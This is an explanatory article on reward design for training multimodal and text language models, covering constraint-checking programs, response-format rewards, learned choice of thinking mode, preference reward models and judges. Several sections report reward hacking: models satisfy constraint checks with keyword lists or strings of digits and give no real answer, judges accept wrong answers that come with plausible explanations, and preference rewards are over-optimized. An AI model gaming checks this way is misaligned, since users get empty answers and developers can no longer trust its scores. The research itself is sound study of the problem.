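The multimodal evidence is less encouraging for instructions that depend on images. Xiao and colleagues used GRPO to train two multimodal models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and InternVL3.5-8B, on their 13,547 prompts. On the team's own benchmark, Qwen3-VL's score rose from 78.7 to 89.3 and InternVL's from 64.6 to 87.6. On MM-IFEval, both models gained about four points on text constraints but barely changed on image-dependent items, where Qwen3-VL went from 51 to 52 and InternVL from 34 to 33.

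Both models also improved on text-only IFEval, by 2.8 and 6.3 points, even though the training prompts were multimodal. This supports the guess that a word limit works the same way with or without a picture. Perceiving what is in the picture seems to be a separate problem that practice with word limits doesn't solve.

### Passing the check without answering the question

The model that received the flower-shop prompt had been trained this way. It repeated the required keywords in bold and never gave a price. The reward did not depend on solving the problem, so a long enough list of keywords could score as high as a correct solution.

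Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found milder cases in widely used models. A panel of three judge models gave DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to a text-only request 9.33 out of 10. When the researchers added a requirement that the response contain exactly five numbers, the model wrote "No." followed by the digits 0 to 4. The program gave this response full credit, and the judges gave it 2.00. Across the frontier models they tested, higher scores on constraints tended to go with lower ratings for the answer. Artificial Analysis, a website that compares AI models, bases its instruction-following score on IFBench's constraint checks alone.

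To test whether training causes the problem, Yoon and colleagues trained text-only models in five configurations, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using the constraint programs as the only reward. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 27.0 to 44.9, but the average quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality fell in every configuration. They also compared three pairs of OLMo 3 checkpoints and found better compliance and worse answers after reinforcement learning in all three, although those models also trained on other tasks.

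Some of the loss may be unavoidable, because the judge rates the response as an answer to the request alone, and a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word will be poor whoever writes it. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model already met the constraints before training. Its earlier answers show that better compliant ones were possible, so the constraints can't explain that part of the loss.

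The damage was worst for word-level constraints, which also produced the largest gains in compliance. Pyatkin and colleagues had reported the jump from 7.0 to 48.1 on these constraints, and some of that jump may have come with the same damage. Their model's score on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares open-ended answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

The improvement was also mostly limited to constraints that programs can check. Yoon and colleagues tested their models on three text-only benchmarks with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a judge to apply. Training on constraint programs alone improved only 14 of 45 scores, and 6 of those came from one configuration, Qwen3-4B in thinking mode.

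This evidence comes from text-only models. Xiao and colleagues' multimodal models gained 1.6 and 2.4 points on MIA-Bench, which gives the most points for describing the image. A model that had learned to list keywords would have lost points, so a collapse like the one in the flower-shop example seems unlikely. Xiao and colleagues used a fifth of Pyatkin and colleagues' learning rate, which may have helped.

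### Remedies and what they cost

The obvious fix is to reward the answer as well as the constraints, so Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model. A response that met at least one constraint gained 1 point if the reward model scored it above a threshold, and lost half a point otherwise. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score dropped to 30.0, erasing most of the gain on unfamiliar constraints. This was one of many possible settings for weighting constraints against preferences, which is a wider problem.

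Yoon and colleagues tried to avoid a second model altogether. Their method, CALIF, starts from Bayes' rule. For a request $q$, constraints $c$ and a response $y$,

$$p(y\mid q,c)\;\propto\;p(c\mid y,q)\;p(y\mid q)$$

The first factor on the right is the chance that the response meets the constraints, which the programs measure. The second is the probability of the response given the request alone, which the usual reward leaves out. This second factor is very small when the reply to a request for an explanation is "No. 0 1 2 3 4".

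Before training, the model writes one response with the constraints and one without. A frozen copy of the model then calculates the average log-probability per token of each, as a reply to the request alone. Call these values $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$. If $\ell$ is the same quantity for a new rollout and $v$ is the fraction of constraints it meets, the reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}v & \text{if }\ell<\ell_0\\ v+0.1 & \text{if }\ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1\text{ and }v>0\\ 0 & \text{if }\ell>\ell_1\text{, or if }v=0\end{cases}$$

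A rollout gets a small bonus if it is at least as natural a reply as the model's earlier attempt under the constraints, but no more predictable than the unconstrained reply. When $\ell_0$ exceeds $\ell_1$, there is no bonus. When the team simply rewarded higher probability, the model began to repeat itself, since repetition is very predictable. The upper limit is meant to prevent this. The results below are for Qwen3-1.7B, a text-only model, on IFBench.

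| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Quality (1–10) | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraint programs only | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Programs plus a direct reward for probability | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| Programs plus CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |

A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model also protected quality, but constraint satisfaction then reached only 23.0. Across all five configurations, CALIF kept less than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction, 7.7 of 18 points, but average quality held at 4.59 and 40 of the 45 rubric scores improved. This seems a good trade for an assistant that people use, provided the original model answers the request well, because CALIF can only keep the trained model's quality near the original's.

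Yoon and colleagues also compared CALIF with a bonus from a judge. On Tülu 3, using the much larger Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge gave a higher quality rating than CALIF (5.43 against 5.23), but CALIF did better on the other ten measures. On Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, CALIF led on seven of the eleven measures. The judge in training used the same instructions as the judge in the final test, which gives judge rewards an advantage on quality ratings. CALIF also needed less compute, since it requires at most one extra pass over each response and no written verdicts.

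Judges remain necessary for soft constraints. In *VerIF*'s experiments on text-only models, removing the judge cut the score on CFBench, a Chinese benchmark scored mostly with checklists, from 72.0 to 59.0. It also cut the IFEval score from 84.5 to 74.7, even though programs can check every constraint there. Removing the program instead cut IFEval to 76.2 and left CFBench slightly higher, at 73.0. The judge therefore helped with both kinds of constraint, and the program mainly with the checkable ones. These results support using both, as Keye does, but they don't show that the combination prevents empty answers. A judge that scores only tone can miss the absence of a price, just as a word counter can.

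Checklists could close that gap. *STAIF* describes a method that derives criteria from each instruction and combines scores from a judge and a program. For the receipt, the criteria might be that the response names only items on the receipt, leaves none out, and keeps to 30 words. The first two cover the request itself, and a string of keywords would fail them.

The quality of such a reward depends on the judge. *MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024), an early multimodal test, found that judge models favoured their own answers, so scores are likely to be somewhat inflated when a developer uses a model to judge its own rollouts. The newer judge in He and colleagues' work looks more reliable, since people agreed with 90% of its decisions about whether a response had violated a visual constraint. Even so, a training run that scores hundreds of thousands of rollouts would give the model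 many chances to find responses that the judge scores wrongly.

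## Rewards for keeping to response formats

A user who asks for a list as JSON can see whether the model complied. The developer's response template matters because a program has to find the answer in the response before anyone can read it.

In thinking mode, opening and closing markers surround the reasoning block. Some templates also put the answer between separate markers or in a box (a typesetting command that draws a frame around the result).

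### What a broken template does

An app that hides the reasoning block also hides the answer if the model never closes the block or closes it only after giving the answer. In the second case, the response contains both markers in the right order, so a program that looks only for the markers would pass it.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Metis-SPECS*, deliberately produced formatting faults to teach a multimodal model its response template before reinforcement learning. They built about 9,000 pairs of responses in which both answers were correct but only one response followed the template. If the response meant to be worse also followed the template, they broke its format in one of five ways. For example, they deleted the markers around the answer and moved the closing reasoning marker to the end, which left the answer inside the reasoning block.

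After preference optimization on these pairs and then reinforcement learning, the model scored 39.17 on MEGA-Bench, a broad multimodal test. The original model scored 35.07, and a brief reinforcement learning run without the format training scored 37.96. The format training therefore accounts for perhaps 1.2 points of the gain, or less if the final run was longer than the brief one.

A reasoning block can also stay open because the model runs out of tokens. NVIDIA tested Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, its multimodal model, with a limit of 16,384 tokens, then added a separate limit of about 13,000 on the reasoning to leave room for an answer. The score on MathVista-Mini, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, rose from 80.3 to 82.8, and the score on Video-MME, a video test, rose from 67.5 to 70.3. NVIDIA suggests that the limit helped by cutting off reasoning that was looping or had gone on too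 long.

### How Qwen3 switches between modes

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a template that lets one text-only model work in both modes. It works like this:

1. The user or developer types a short command, the think flag or the no-think flag, in the user's message or in the developer's standing instructions.
2. If there is no flag, the model thinks. The Qwen team included training examples without flags to establish this default.
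3. In thinking mode, the model opens the block, reasons, closes the block and answers.
4. In non-thinking mode, the model opens the block, closes it immediately and answers.
5. If a conversation contains several flags, the model follows the latest. The team taught this by inserting flags at random points in long conversations.

For example, a user might paste in the text of a receipt, set the no-think flag, and ask for the total. In the next message, the user sets the think flag and asks how to split the bill. If a third message has no flag, the model should still think.

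The empty block gives every response the same structure, so software can handle both modes in the same way. It also gives developers a more forceful way to turn thinking off. The software can write the empty block itself and let the model continue from there, which doesn't depend on the model following a flag.

Software can also close a reasoning block early. When the reasoning reaches a limit set by the user, the software inserts a sentence saying that time is short, followed by the closing marker, and the model answers from the reasoning it has so far. The Qwen team did not train the model to do this and reports that the ability came from learning both modes.

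During general RL, the team rewarded the model for obeying the flags and for using the markers consistently.

### The four formats in Keye-VL-1.5

The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* names four formats that alignment RL should enforce in this multimodal model:

- Think then answer: the model reasons in a block and then replies, as it might when splitting a bill.
- Agentic thinking: the name suggests reasoning that includes actions. The closest match in the team's description is its news questions, where the model searches the internet and summarises the results inside its reasoning.
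- Automatic choice: the model decides whether the question needs reasoning.
- No thinking: the model replies directly, for example with the restaurant's name.

A rule-based reward checks these formats as well as JSON, markdown and code, so the same kind of program checks both user-requested formats and developer templates. The team's examples of reasoning formats for this reward leave out agentic thinking, perhaps because a judge model already scores the searches and summaries.

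Automatic choice is the hardest of the four to reward. A program can confirm that a response follows one of the two permitted layouts, but the layout doesn't show whether the question needed reasoning.

### Three ways to score a template

Most format checks are short. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) trains multimodal models with a score of 1 if the response matches a pattern (a reasoning block, then a boxed answer) and 0 otherwise. The reasoning block can contain any text or be empty, and the pattern doesn't limit the number of boxes. For three models that don't write reasoning markers, a looser version requires only the box. *Towards Omnidirectional Reasoning with 360-R1* (2025) also trains a multimodal model, using a binary score for whether the sections are present, in order and correctly nested.

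The developer then has to combine the format score with the score for the answer. One option is to make the template a condition, so that a response with any format error scores 0 even if the answer is right. Another is to add the two scores, as in *LMM-R1* (2025), which trained a multimodal model with 3 billion parameters:

$$r(y)=\alpha\, r_f(y)+r_a(y)$$

Here $r_a(y)$ is the accuracy score for response $y$, $r_f(y)$ is the format score, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the format score. Chen and colleagues give 1 for a correct answer and add 0.5 for a correct format.

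NVIDIA also adds the two scores in its image RL, but gives partial credit for format. A response gets full format marks for one reasoning block followed by one boxed answer, and partial marks if it has extra blocks or boxes.

The table shows all three methods applied to four rollouts on the receipt, with advantages in brackets. The added term uses Chen and colleagues' values, and the last column is based on an assumed deduction of half the format marks for a small format error.

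| Rollout | Template as a condition | Added term | Added term with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: €13.80, template correct | 1 (+1.73) | 1.50 (+1.34) | 1.50 (+1.15) |
| B: €13.80, but boxed twice | 0 (−0.58) | 1.00 (+0.45) | 1.25 (+0.73) |
| C: wrong amount, template correct | 0 (−0.58) | 0.50 (−0.45) | 0.50 (−0.52) |
| D: wrong amount, block never closed | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−1.34) | 0 (−1.36) |

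If a response must follow the template to be rewarded, training makes B's correct arithmetic less probable, just as it does D's failure. NVIDIA wanted to avoid this because small format errors are common in multimodal models that have just finished supervised fine-tuning. It still kept some penalty to discourage long responses with several answers. For example, a response that boxes three different amounts shouldn't get full marks just because one of them is €13.80.

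Rewarding correct answers only when they follow the template does the most harm when few rollouts qualify, as is likely early in training. The same is true of an all-or-nothing reward for constraints. If a model gets 30% of answers right and independently follows the template 20% of the time, about 37% of groups of 16 rollouts will contain no rewarded rollout, compared with about 0.3% if the reward ignored format.

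Adding a format score to the reward can reinforce the template without teaching the model anything about the problem, because a rollout with a correct template still gets a positive advantage when every answer in its group is wrong. This effect fades during training. Once every rollout follows the template, the format score is the same for all of them and drops out of the advantages.

That may be why the Qwen team could do without a format reward in Qwen3-VL's reasoning RL. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the team relied instead on prompts that specified the format for each task. The accuracy reward probably helped too, since a correct answer would score 0 if the checking program couldn't find it.

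Prompts did not prevent every error, and in general RL the Qwen team scored format by rule and added its set of prompts that provoke faults. It also used judge models that compare a response with a reference answer, partly because fixed rules can reject a valid response that is formatted or phrased unusually. NVIDIA had a similar concern but changed the scores rather than the checker.

### Learning when to think

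With flags, someone outside the model chooses the mode. *KAT-V1* (2025), a paper on a text-only model from Kuaishou, describes training with similar on and off markers as a first step towards a model that chooses the mode itself.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model when to reason because the choice is part of the rollout and receives the same advantage as the rest of it. If rollouts with reasoning are right more often than those without it on a certain kind of problem, training makes reasoning more likely on such problems. In *Thinkless* (2025), a text-only model trained this way became more likely to reason as problems got harder, and answered simple arithmetic directly.

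In *Learning When to Think* (2025), one trained text-only model used reasoning for the harder problems, so its scores for each mode can be misread as showing that reasoning made its answers worse. The model was right 90.1% of the time when it answered directly and 56.4% of the time when it reasoned, although the reasoned responses were about three times as long.

Kuaishou's first Keye-VL model showed a similar pattern. The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) compares how often the model selected thinking mode on four benchmarks. It used thinking mode most often on MathVista and on MMStar, a test of visual reasoning, though it still answered most of those questions directly. It rarely used thinking mode on HallusionBench, which tests for errors about what an image shows, and never on the text-reading test OCRBench. These choices look sensible, but checking whether they were right would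 require comparing both modes on the same questions.

The main risk is that the model settles on either reasoning or direct answers for all questions. If reasoning does better on average early in training, every update makes it more common, and soon there are few direct answers to compare it with. When only 2% of answers are direct, about 72% of groups of 16 rollouts contain none. The model can then no longer learn that some questions don't need reasoning. A strong penalty on reasoning can instead make the model settle on direct answers.

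Developers can guard against this before or during reinforcement learning. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) starts from examples that answer every question in both modes, so that developers' guesses about which questions need reasoning don't bias the model. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes AdaptThink, a method that encourages direct answers as long as accuracy doesn't drop and adjusts sampling so that training keeps exploring both modes.

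### Switch-Reasoner

The most detailed multimodal attempt is *Switch-Reasoner* (Fang, Fu and colleagues, July 2026), which treats thinking as a tool that the model can call. The model is prompted to answer directly if it can do so reliably, and otherwise to request the thinking tool. If it requests the tool, it receives a second prompt to reason and then answer. The choice of mode is therefore easy to see and to reward.

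Two mechanisms keep both modes in use. In one, the training code checks after each batch how often the model used each mode and how accurate each mode was, ignoring responses with invalid formats. If direct answers were more accurate by over two percentage points but made up less than 20% of responses, the code reduces the rewards for thinking in the next batch. If thinking was more accurate by that margin but direct answers made up over 80% of responses, it reduces the rewards for direct answers. If either mode falls below 2% of responses, the code reduces the rewards for the other, regardless of accuracy.

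The other mechanism works on individual questions. For each one, the model writes four direct answers and four with reasoning, and the code compares the success rates:

- If reasoning succeeds at least 50 percentage points more often, the question needs thinking.
- If at least 75% of direct answers are right and reasoning does at least 25 points worse, a direct answer is safe.
- Otherwise the question is uncertain, and the code expresses no preference.

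A rollout gains 0.03 for choosing the preferred mode and loses 0.03 for choosing the other. Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, even this small difference can produce large advantages. If four rollouts are all correct and only one uses the preferred mode, that rollout receives a reward of 1.03 and the other three receive 0.97. The advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58.

A question that both modes always get right counts as uncertain. This part of the reward therefore favours direct answers only where reasoning makes the answer worse, not simply because they use less compute.

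Fang and colleagues trained the multimodal models Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on a mixture of 11 tasks. They compared the resulting models with ones trained to always think or always answer directly.

| Model and training | Mathematics | General tasks | Average of 11 tasks | Share of responses with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, always direct | 43.40 | 64.08 | 65.02 | 0% |
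| 4B, always thinking | 71.90 | 64.84 | 70.66 | 100% |
| 4B, Switch-Reasoner | 67.23 | 68.26 | 71.60 | 51.53% |
| 8B, always direct | 48.23 | 64.03 | 65.83 | 0% |
| 8B, always thinking | 73.57 | 66.19 | 71.86 | 100% |
| 8B, Switch-Reasoner | 68.80 | 68.78 | 72.22 | 37.73% |

Switch-Reasoner greatly reduces reasoning, and its average score is slightly higher than with constant thinking. But mathematics scores fell by almost five points in both models, so the models evidently skipped reasoning on some problems that needed it. This drop doesn't show in the average because 6 of the 11 tasks are in the general group, where Switch-Reasoner did best. If the four task groups (general, mathematics, charts and documents, and locating objects) counted equally, constant thinking would score higher by about 0.6 points for the smaller model and 0.9 for the larger.

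The share of responses with thinking was also hard to control, at least in the smaller model. Using eight test answers per mode instead of four raised the share from 52% to 57%, and using two raised it to 72%. It rose to 74% when the weights were changed to favour direct answers, which should have lowered it. Loosening the definition of a safe direct answer to include ties cut the share to 13% and lowered the average score to 68.32. The average stayed between 70.4 and 71.6 in all the other variants, so quite different shares of responses with thinking gave similar scores.

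A program can check the answers to all of these tasks, and the method needs those checks to determine which mode did better. For a question such as whether the lunch was expensive, a developer would need a judge or a reward model to compare the two modes.

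## Rewards for preferred answers to open-ended questions

No program can check a reply about whether the lunch was expensive, so developers collect comparisons instead. In each one, a person or a model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that comparisons are often easier to collect and more reliable than numerical scores. But GRPO and GSPO need a number for every rollout, so developers have to turn the comparisons into scores.

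### Turning comparisons into scores

The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one response to the other:

$$P(y_A\succ y_B\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_A)}}{e^{r(x,y_A)}+e^{r(x,y_B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_A)-r(x,y_B))}}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the left side is the probability that someone prefers $y_A$ to $y_B$.

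Suppose response A works out that lunch cost €13.80 per person and adds that whether this is expensive depends on the city. Response B is "Yes, quite." A reward model in training scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time.

The training code then compares this prediction with the annotator's choice. The penalty, which the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls the logistic loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to that choice. It is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Choosing B, the less likely response, also changes the scores more, by an amount proportional to 0.73 instead of 0.27. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score responses that nobody has compared.

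Only the gap between scores matters. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean anyway.

The model's main weakness is that it gives each response one score, as if everyone had the same taste. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* criticises this as a strong assumption. Suppose 60% of users prefer a short answer to the lunch question and 40% prefer a detailed one. The fitted gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, in favour of the short answer. Reinforcement learning can then turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the ideal result of training is

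$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the original model wrote both answers equally often, the trained model writes the short one 60% of the time when $\beta=1$, but 98% of the time when $\beta=0.1$. With the weaker penalty, the 40% of people who wanted detail hardly ever get it. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) points out that the formula only reweights responses the original model could already write.

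### Scalar models, pairwise models and judges

A scalar reward model scores one response at a time with a single number, so scoring a group of 16 rollouts requires running it 16 times. Developers usually build it by adding an output layer, called a reward head, to a language model. DeepSeek-AI did this for DeepSeek-R1, its text-only model.

A pairwise model takes two responses together and predicts which is better. It can use one response to find faults in the other, for instance when they give different totals for the same receipt. It can also represent circular preferences, which Bradley-Terry scores cannot. *RRM* (2024), a paper on text-only reward models, cites both experiments and theory in favour of pairwise models. However, they can require a lot of compute, since comparing every pair in a group of 16 responses takes 120 evaluations, and their predictions are sensitive to which response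 comes first.

A judge works from written instructions, so it needs no training on preferences. The judges in Keye-VL-1.5's alignment RL compare responses with reference answers and check the reasoning for consistency. For prompts about security and ethics, they look for political errors, misinformation and offensive content.

If there is no reference answer, the developer can write a rubric for a judge to apply. According to the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report*, Kuaishou did this for the model's video captions. The judge checks whether a caption has the right subjects, actions, scene, on-screen text and order of events, covers the whole video, and invents nothing. A developer can change a rubric in minutes, but changing how a trained reward model scores answers takes new comparisons and more training.

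### Keye's reward model

The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* describes a pairwise reward model that the Keye team trained for tasks with no reference answer. The team built it from Keye-VL-Preview, the predecessor of Keye-VL-1.5. The reward model takes as input the user's query, two responses and a definition of the task.

In non-thinking mode, the reward model gives its verdict immediately. In thinking mode, it assesses each response separately on nine dimensions and then writes an overall evaluation. The team names four of the nine: credibility, correctness, redundancy and relevance. For the lunch question, correctness would cover whether the response has the right total, and relevance would cover whether it says if the lunch was expensive. Thinking mode takes longer, but people can read the assessment and see where it went wrong.

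Training had three steps:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on two public sets of comparisons, R1-Reward and MMPR, and on responses from Keye-VL-Preview that people had labelled.
2. A final round of supervised training on pairs whose better response was the shorter one.
3. Reinforcement learning, with rewards for the right verdict and the right format. Some pairs set a wrong response from Keye-VL-Preview against a right one from a larger model, and others came from MMPR. The team removed pairs whose responses differed greatly in length.

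The round on shorter responses was meant to correct the reward model's bias toward long ones. To see how such a bias can arise, suppose the longer response is better in 650 of 1,000 training pairs because thorough answers take more words. A reward model could then reach 65% accuracy by always choosing the longer response. Adding 300 pairs in which the shorter response is better would cut the accuracy of this shortcut to 50%, the same as guessing.

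The Keye team trained on these pairs at the end instead of mixing them in, which could overcorrect and teach a preference for short answers. Removing pairs with large length differences from the reinforcement learning data probably reduced that risk. The team doesn't report how strong the bias was before or after the correction, and its technical report has no section evaluating the reward model.

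The reinforcement learning pairs could also have taught a different shortcut, which is to recognise the larger model's style. That is enough to earn the reward where the wrong response always comes from Keye-VL-Preview and the right one from a larger model. The MMPR pairs may have limited this problem.

The team also doesn't explain how it turns a verdict on two responses into a score for one rollout. When the team updates its cold-start examples, it only needs to compare each new response with an existing one. In alignment RL, however, GSPO needs a separate reward for each rollout. The team could have compared every rollout with a fixed response, as StepFun did for STEP3-VL-10B, or compared the rollouts with each other.

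These methods can give different training signals. If four rollouts all beat a fixed response, they all score 1 and the model learns nothing. If the reward is instead the share of comparisons each rollout wins against the others, the same rollouts might score 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, with advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. But comparing rollouts only with each other also gives the best one a positive advantage when all four are bad.

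### Learning from stored pairs

The Keye team had already trained the model on preferences before the cold start, using mixed preference optimization (MPO). MPO uses a stored set of better and worse responses, so it needs no rollouts or reward model during training. Its loss has three parts. The first makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one, the second treats each response as good or bad on its own, and the third trains the model to imitate the better response, as in supervised fine-tuning.

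The relative part comes from a method called direct preference optimization. It is the Bradley-Terry loss again, but with the model's own probabilities in place of a reward model's scores:

$$L=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y^+$ is the better response, $y^-$ is the worse one, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the implied chance of preferring $y^+$ is 50%. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of $y^+$ and halves that of $y^-$, the chance rises only to 53%, so the loss keeps increasing the probability of $y^+$ relative to that of $y^-$.

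Many of the pairs concern accuracy more than taste. For Keye-VL-Preview, the *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* lists 50,000 pairs that each contain a correct response and a convincing but bad one from another model. Another 10,000 pairs cover tasks on which Keye-VL-Preview did poorly, and use its own low-scoring outputs as the worse responses.

In the Keye-VL-1.5 experiments with 128,000 examples, MPO raised the average over eight multimodal benchmarks from 67.80 to 70.34, and the HallusionBench score from 51.44 to 55.76. The team says every benchmark improved, but its table shows the text-reading score falling from 86.6 to 85.7. These benchmarks mostly test whether answers are right, so they are weak evidence about whether people like the answers.

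Stored pairs can't correct a fault that develops after they were collected. If the model starts opening every reply with a compliment, and no stored response does so, MPO has no example of the fault to discourage. Alignment RL scores fresh rollouts, so it can penalise the compliments as soon as they appear. It can also make them more common if the reward model gives them high scores.

In the final stage of training Keye-VL-Preview, its developers repeatedly sampled new responses, scored them with rules and prompted models, paired good ones with bad ones, and ran MPO on the pairs. *NEXT* (2026) describes a multimodal model for recommending videos. That model's training ends instead with GRPO on fresh rollouts, using rewards that favour concise answers, stable formatting, faithful use of evidence, and a clear distinction between observations and inferences about the viewer's intent.

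### When a fluent answer misdescribes the image

Suppose the assistant replies that the lunch came to €31.40, or about €10.50 each, which is reasonable for a sit-down meal in most cities. The total on the receipt is €41.40. A judge has to read the receipt to find this mistake, because the arithmetic is right and the caveat is sensible.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how easily judges accept such answers. The researchers gave 14 multimodal judges 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke false descriptions. Each question came with one fixed answer, which was wrong in 96 cases and right in 84. The judges saw the image but no reference answer. The researchers varied only the explanation attached to the answer.

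| Explanation | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 76.7% |
| Ordinary justification | 70.3% | 87.4% |
| Chain of reasoning | 71.4% | 88.3% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 70.1% | 87.4% |

The explanations made judges more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, without clearly changing their ability to tell them apart. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could easily miss this increase in acceptance.

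The content of the explanation mattered more than its rhetoric. Generic filler made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. Cai and colleagues tested 41 persuasion techniques and found no correlation between how persuasive an explanation sounded and how many more wrong answers judges accepted.

If every rollout in a GRPO group has an equally plausible explanation, much of this effect should cancel out, because the training code subtracts the group's mean reward. The effect is more harmful when only some rollouts include an explanation. On average, judges accepted a wrong answer with a chain of reasoning almost as often as a right answer with none. Qwen3-VL-8B accepted the wrong answer more often, at 87.5% against 79.3%. Training with that judge could therefore teach a model to write explanations instead of looking more carefully at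 the image. Cai and colleagues tested only judgements, so this remains a prediction.

The effect of explanations depends heavily on the judge. The eight open-source judges rejected wrong answers about 20 percentage points less often when the answers came with explanations, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected them slightly or considerably more often. Even Luna was misled on a separate dataset. Warning the judges or asking them to solve the question first gave limited and inconsistent protection.

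A reference answer should help the judge, which can then compare the total on a receipt, for example, with a known figure. For open-ended questions, the alternative is a judge that examines the image more carefully. *MJ1* (2026) trains a multimodal judge to tie its verdict to visual evidence, and reports that a structured check against the image improved accuracy even before training.

### Accuracy on reward benchmarks

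Benchmarks for reward models consist of pairs in which one response is known to be better. The accuracy is the share of pairs in which the scorer picks that response, and guessing gives 50%. VL-RewardBench has 1,247 multimodal pairs. *Learning What Matters* (2026) reports these results on it:

| Scorer | General questions | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, as judge | 41.70 | 34.50 | 58.20 | 41.50 |
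| GPT-4o, as judge | 49.10 | 67.60 | 70.50 | 65.80 |
| MM-RLHF-Reward (2025) | 45.04 | 50.45 | 57.55 | 50.15 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward (2025) | 80.11 | 65.29 | 60.25 | 66.16 |
| Skywork-VL-Reward (2025) | 65.75 | 79.84 | 60.88 | 72.98 |

On hallucination, GPT-4o-mini did much worse than guessing, usually preferring the response with the false description. Of the two best reward models, IXC-2.5-Reward is better on general questions and Skywork-VL-Reward is better at catching hallucinations, so the overall score is a poor guide to which one suits a particular set of prompts.

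Newer models have improved slightly on these figures. *Rationale Matters* (2026) reports 75.22% on VL-RewardBench for a reward model that writes its own criteria before judging, compared with 71.92% for R1-Reward, a 2025 model. On Multimodal RewardBench, which has 5,000 samples and includes knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety, the scores are 85.6% and 82.2%. Even the higher-scoring model picks the worse response in about a quarter of the pairs on VL-RewardBench and a seventh on Multimodal RewardBench.

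*MJ1* claims the best result on Multimodal RewardBench 2. Three of the benchmark's four parts cover generating images, editing them, or mixing them with text. Only the fourth, on reasoning, is close to the work of an assistant that replies in text.

A reward model with higher benchmark accuracy may not be more useful. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes two multimodal scorers that reached 59.7% and 60.3% on Multimodal RewardBench. On VL-RewardBench, the second scorer did better on hallucination pairs (78.4% versus 72.0%), but the first did better on reasoning pairs (63.4% versus 56.8%).

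The researchers also used scorers to pick the best of several model responses, a task closer to what a reward does in training. Across eight combinations of captioning and question answering, benchmark accuracy did not predict how much a scorer helped. In one comparison, the smaller scorer beat the larger by 3.6 points, although the larger had the better benchmark score.

One reason to distrust a single accuracy figure is that some mistakes do more damage than others in reinforcement learning. Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of rollouts, but a consistent mistake, such as favouring longer answers, pushes the model in the same direction every time.

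### Why DeepSeek-R1 used preference rewards late

DeepSeek-AI dealt with this risk by keeping the preference training short. The last reinforcement learning stage for DeepSeek-R1, a text-only model, ran for 1,700 steps. The developers added general instruction data and preference rewards only in the final 400, because they found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. StepFun's preference training for the multimodal STEP3-VL-10B was similar in length, at 300 iterations.

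A graph in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* shows that the score from the helpfulness reward model keeps rising during training while performance on Codeforces programming contests falls.

This happened even though the developers had built the reward model carefully. They used DeepSeek-V3, an earlier text-only model, to compare each pair of responses four times in random order. They averaged the results, dropped pairs with only a small difference, and kept the better and worse responses similar in length across the dataset. This left 66,000 pairs. The reward model scored only the final answer, so that preferences would interfere less with the reasoning. A separate safety model evaluated the whole response, including the reasoning.

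The graph is good evidence that training on this reward for too long does harm, but it doesn't show which flaw the model exploited. The labels came from DeepSeek-V3, so the reward model could have learned DeepSeek-V3's preferences along with any human ones.

The finished DeepSeek-R1 did not show the harm on the same test. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version published in *Nature*, reports that the model's Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 before the last stage to 2,029 after it. The limit of 400 steps probably helped, although the gain from the 1,300 earlier steps on reasoning could have hidden a small loss.

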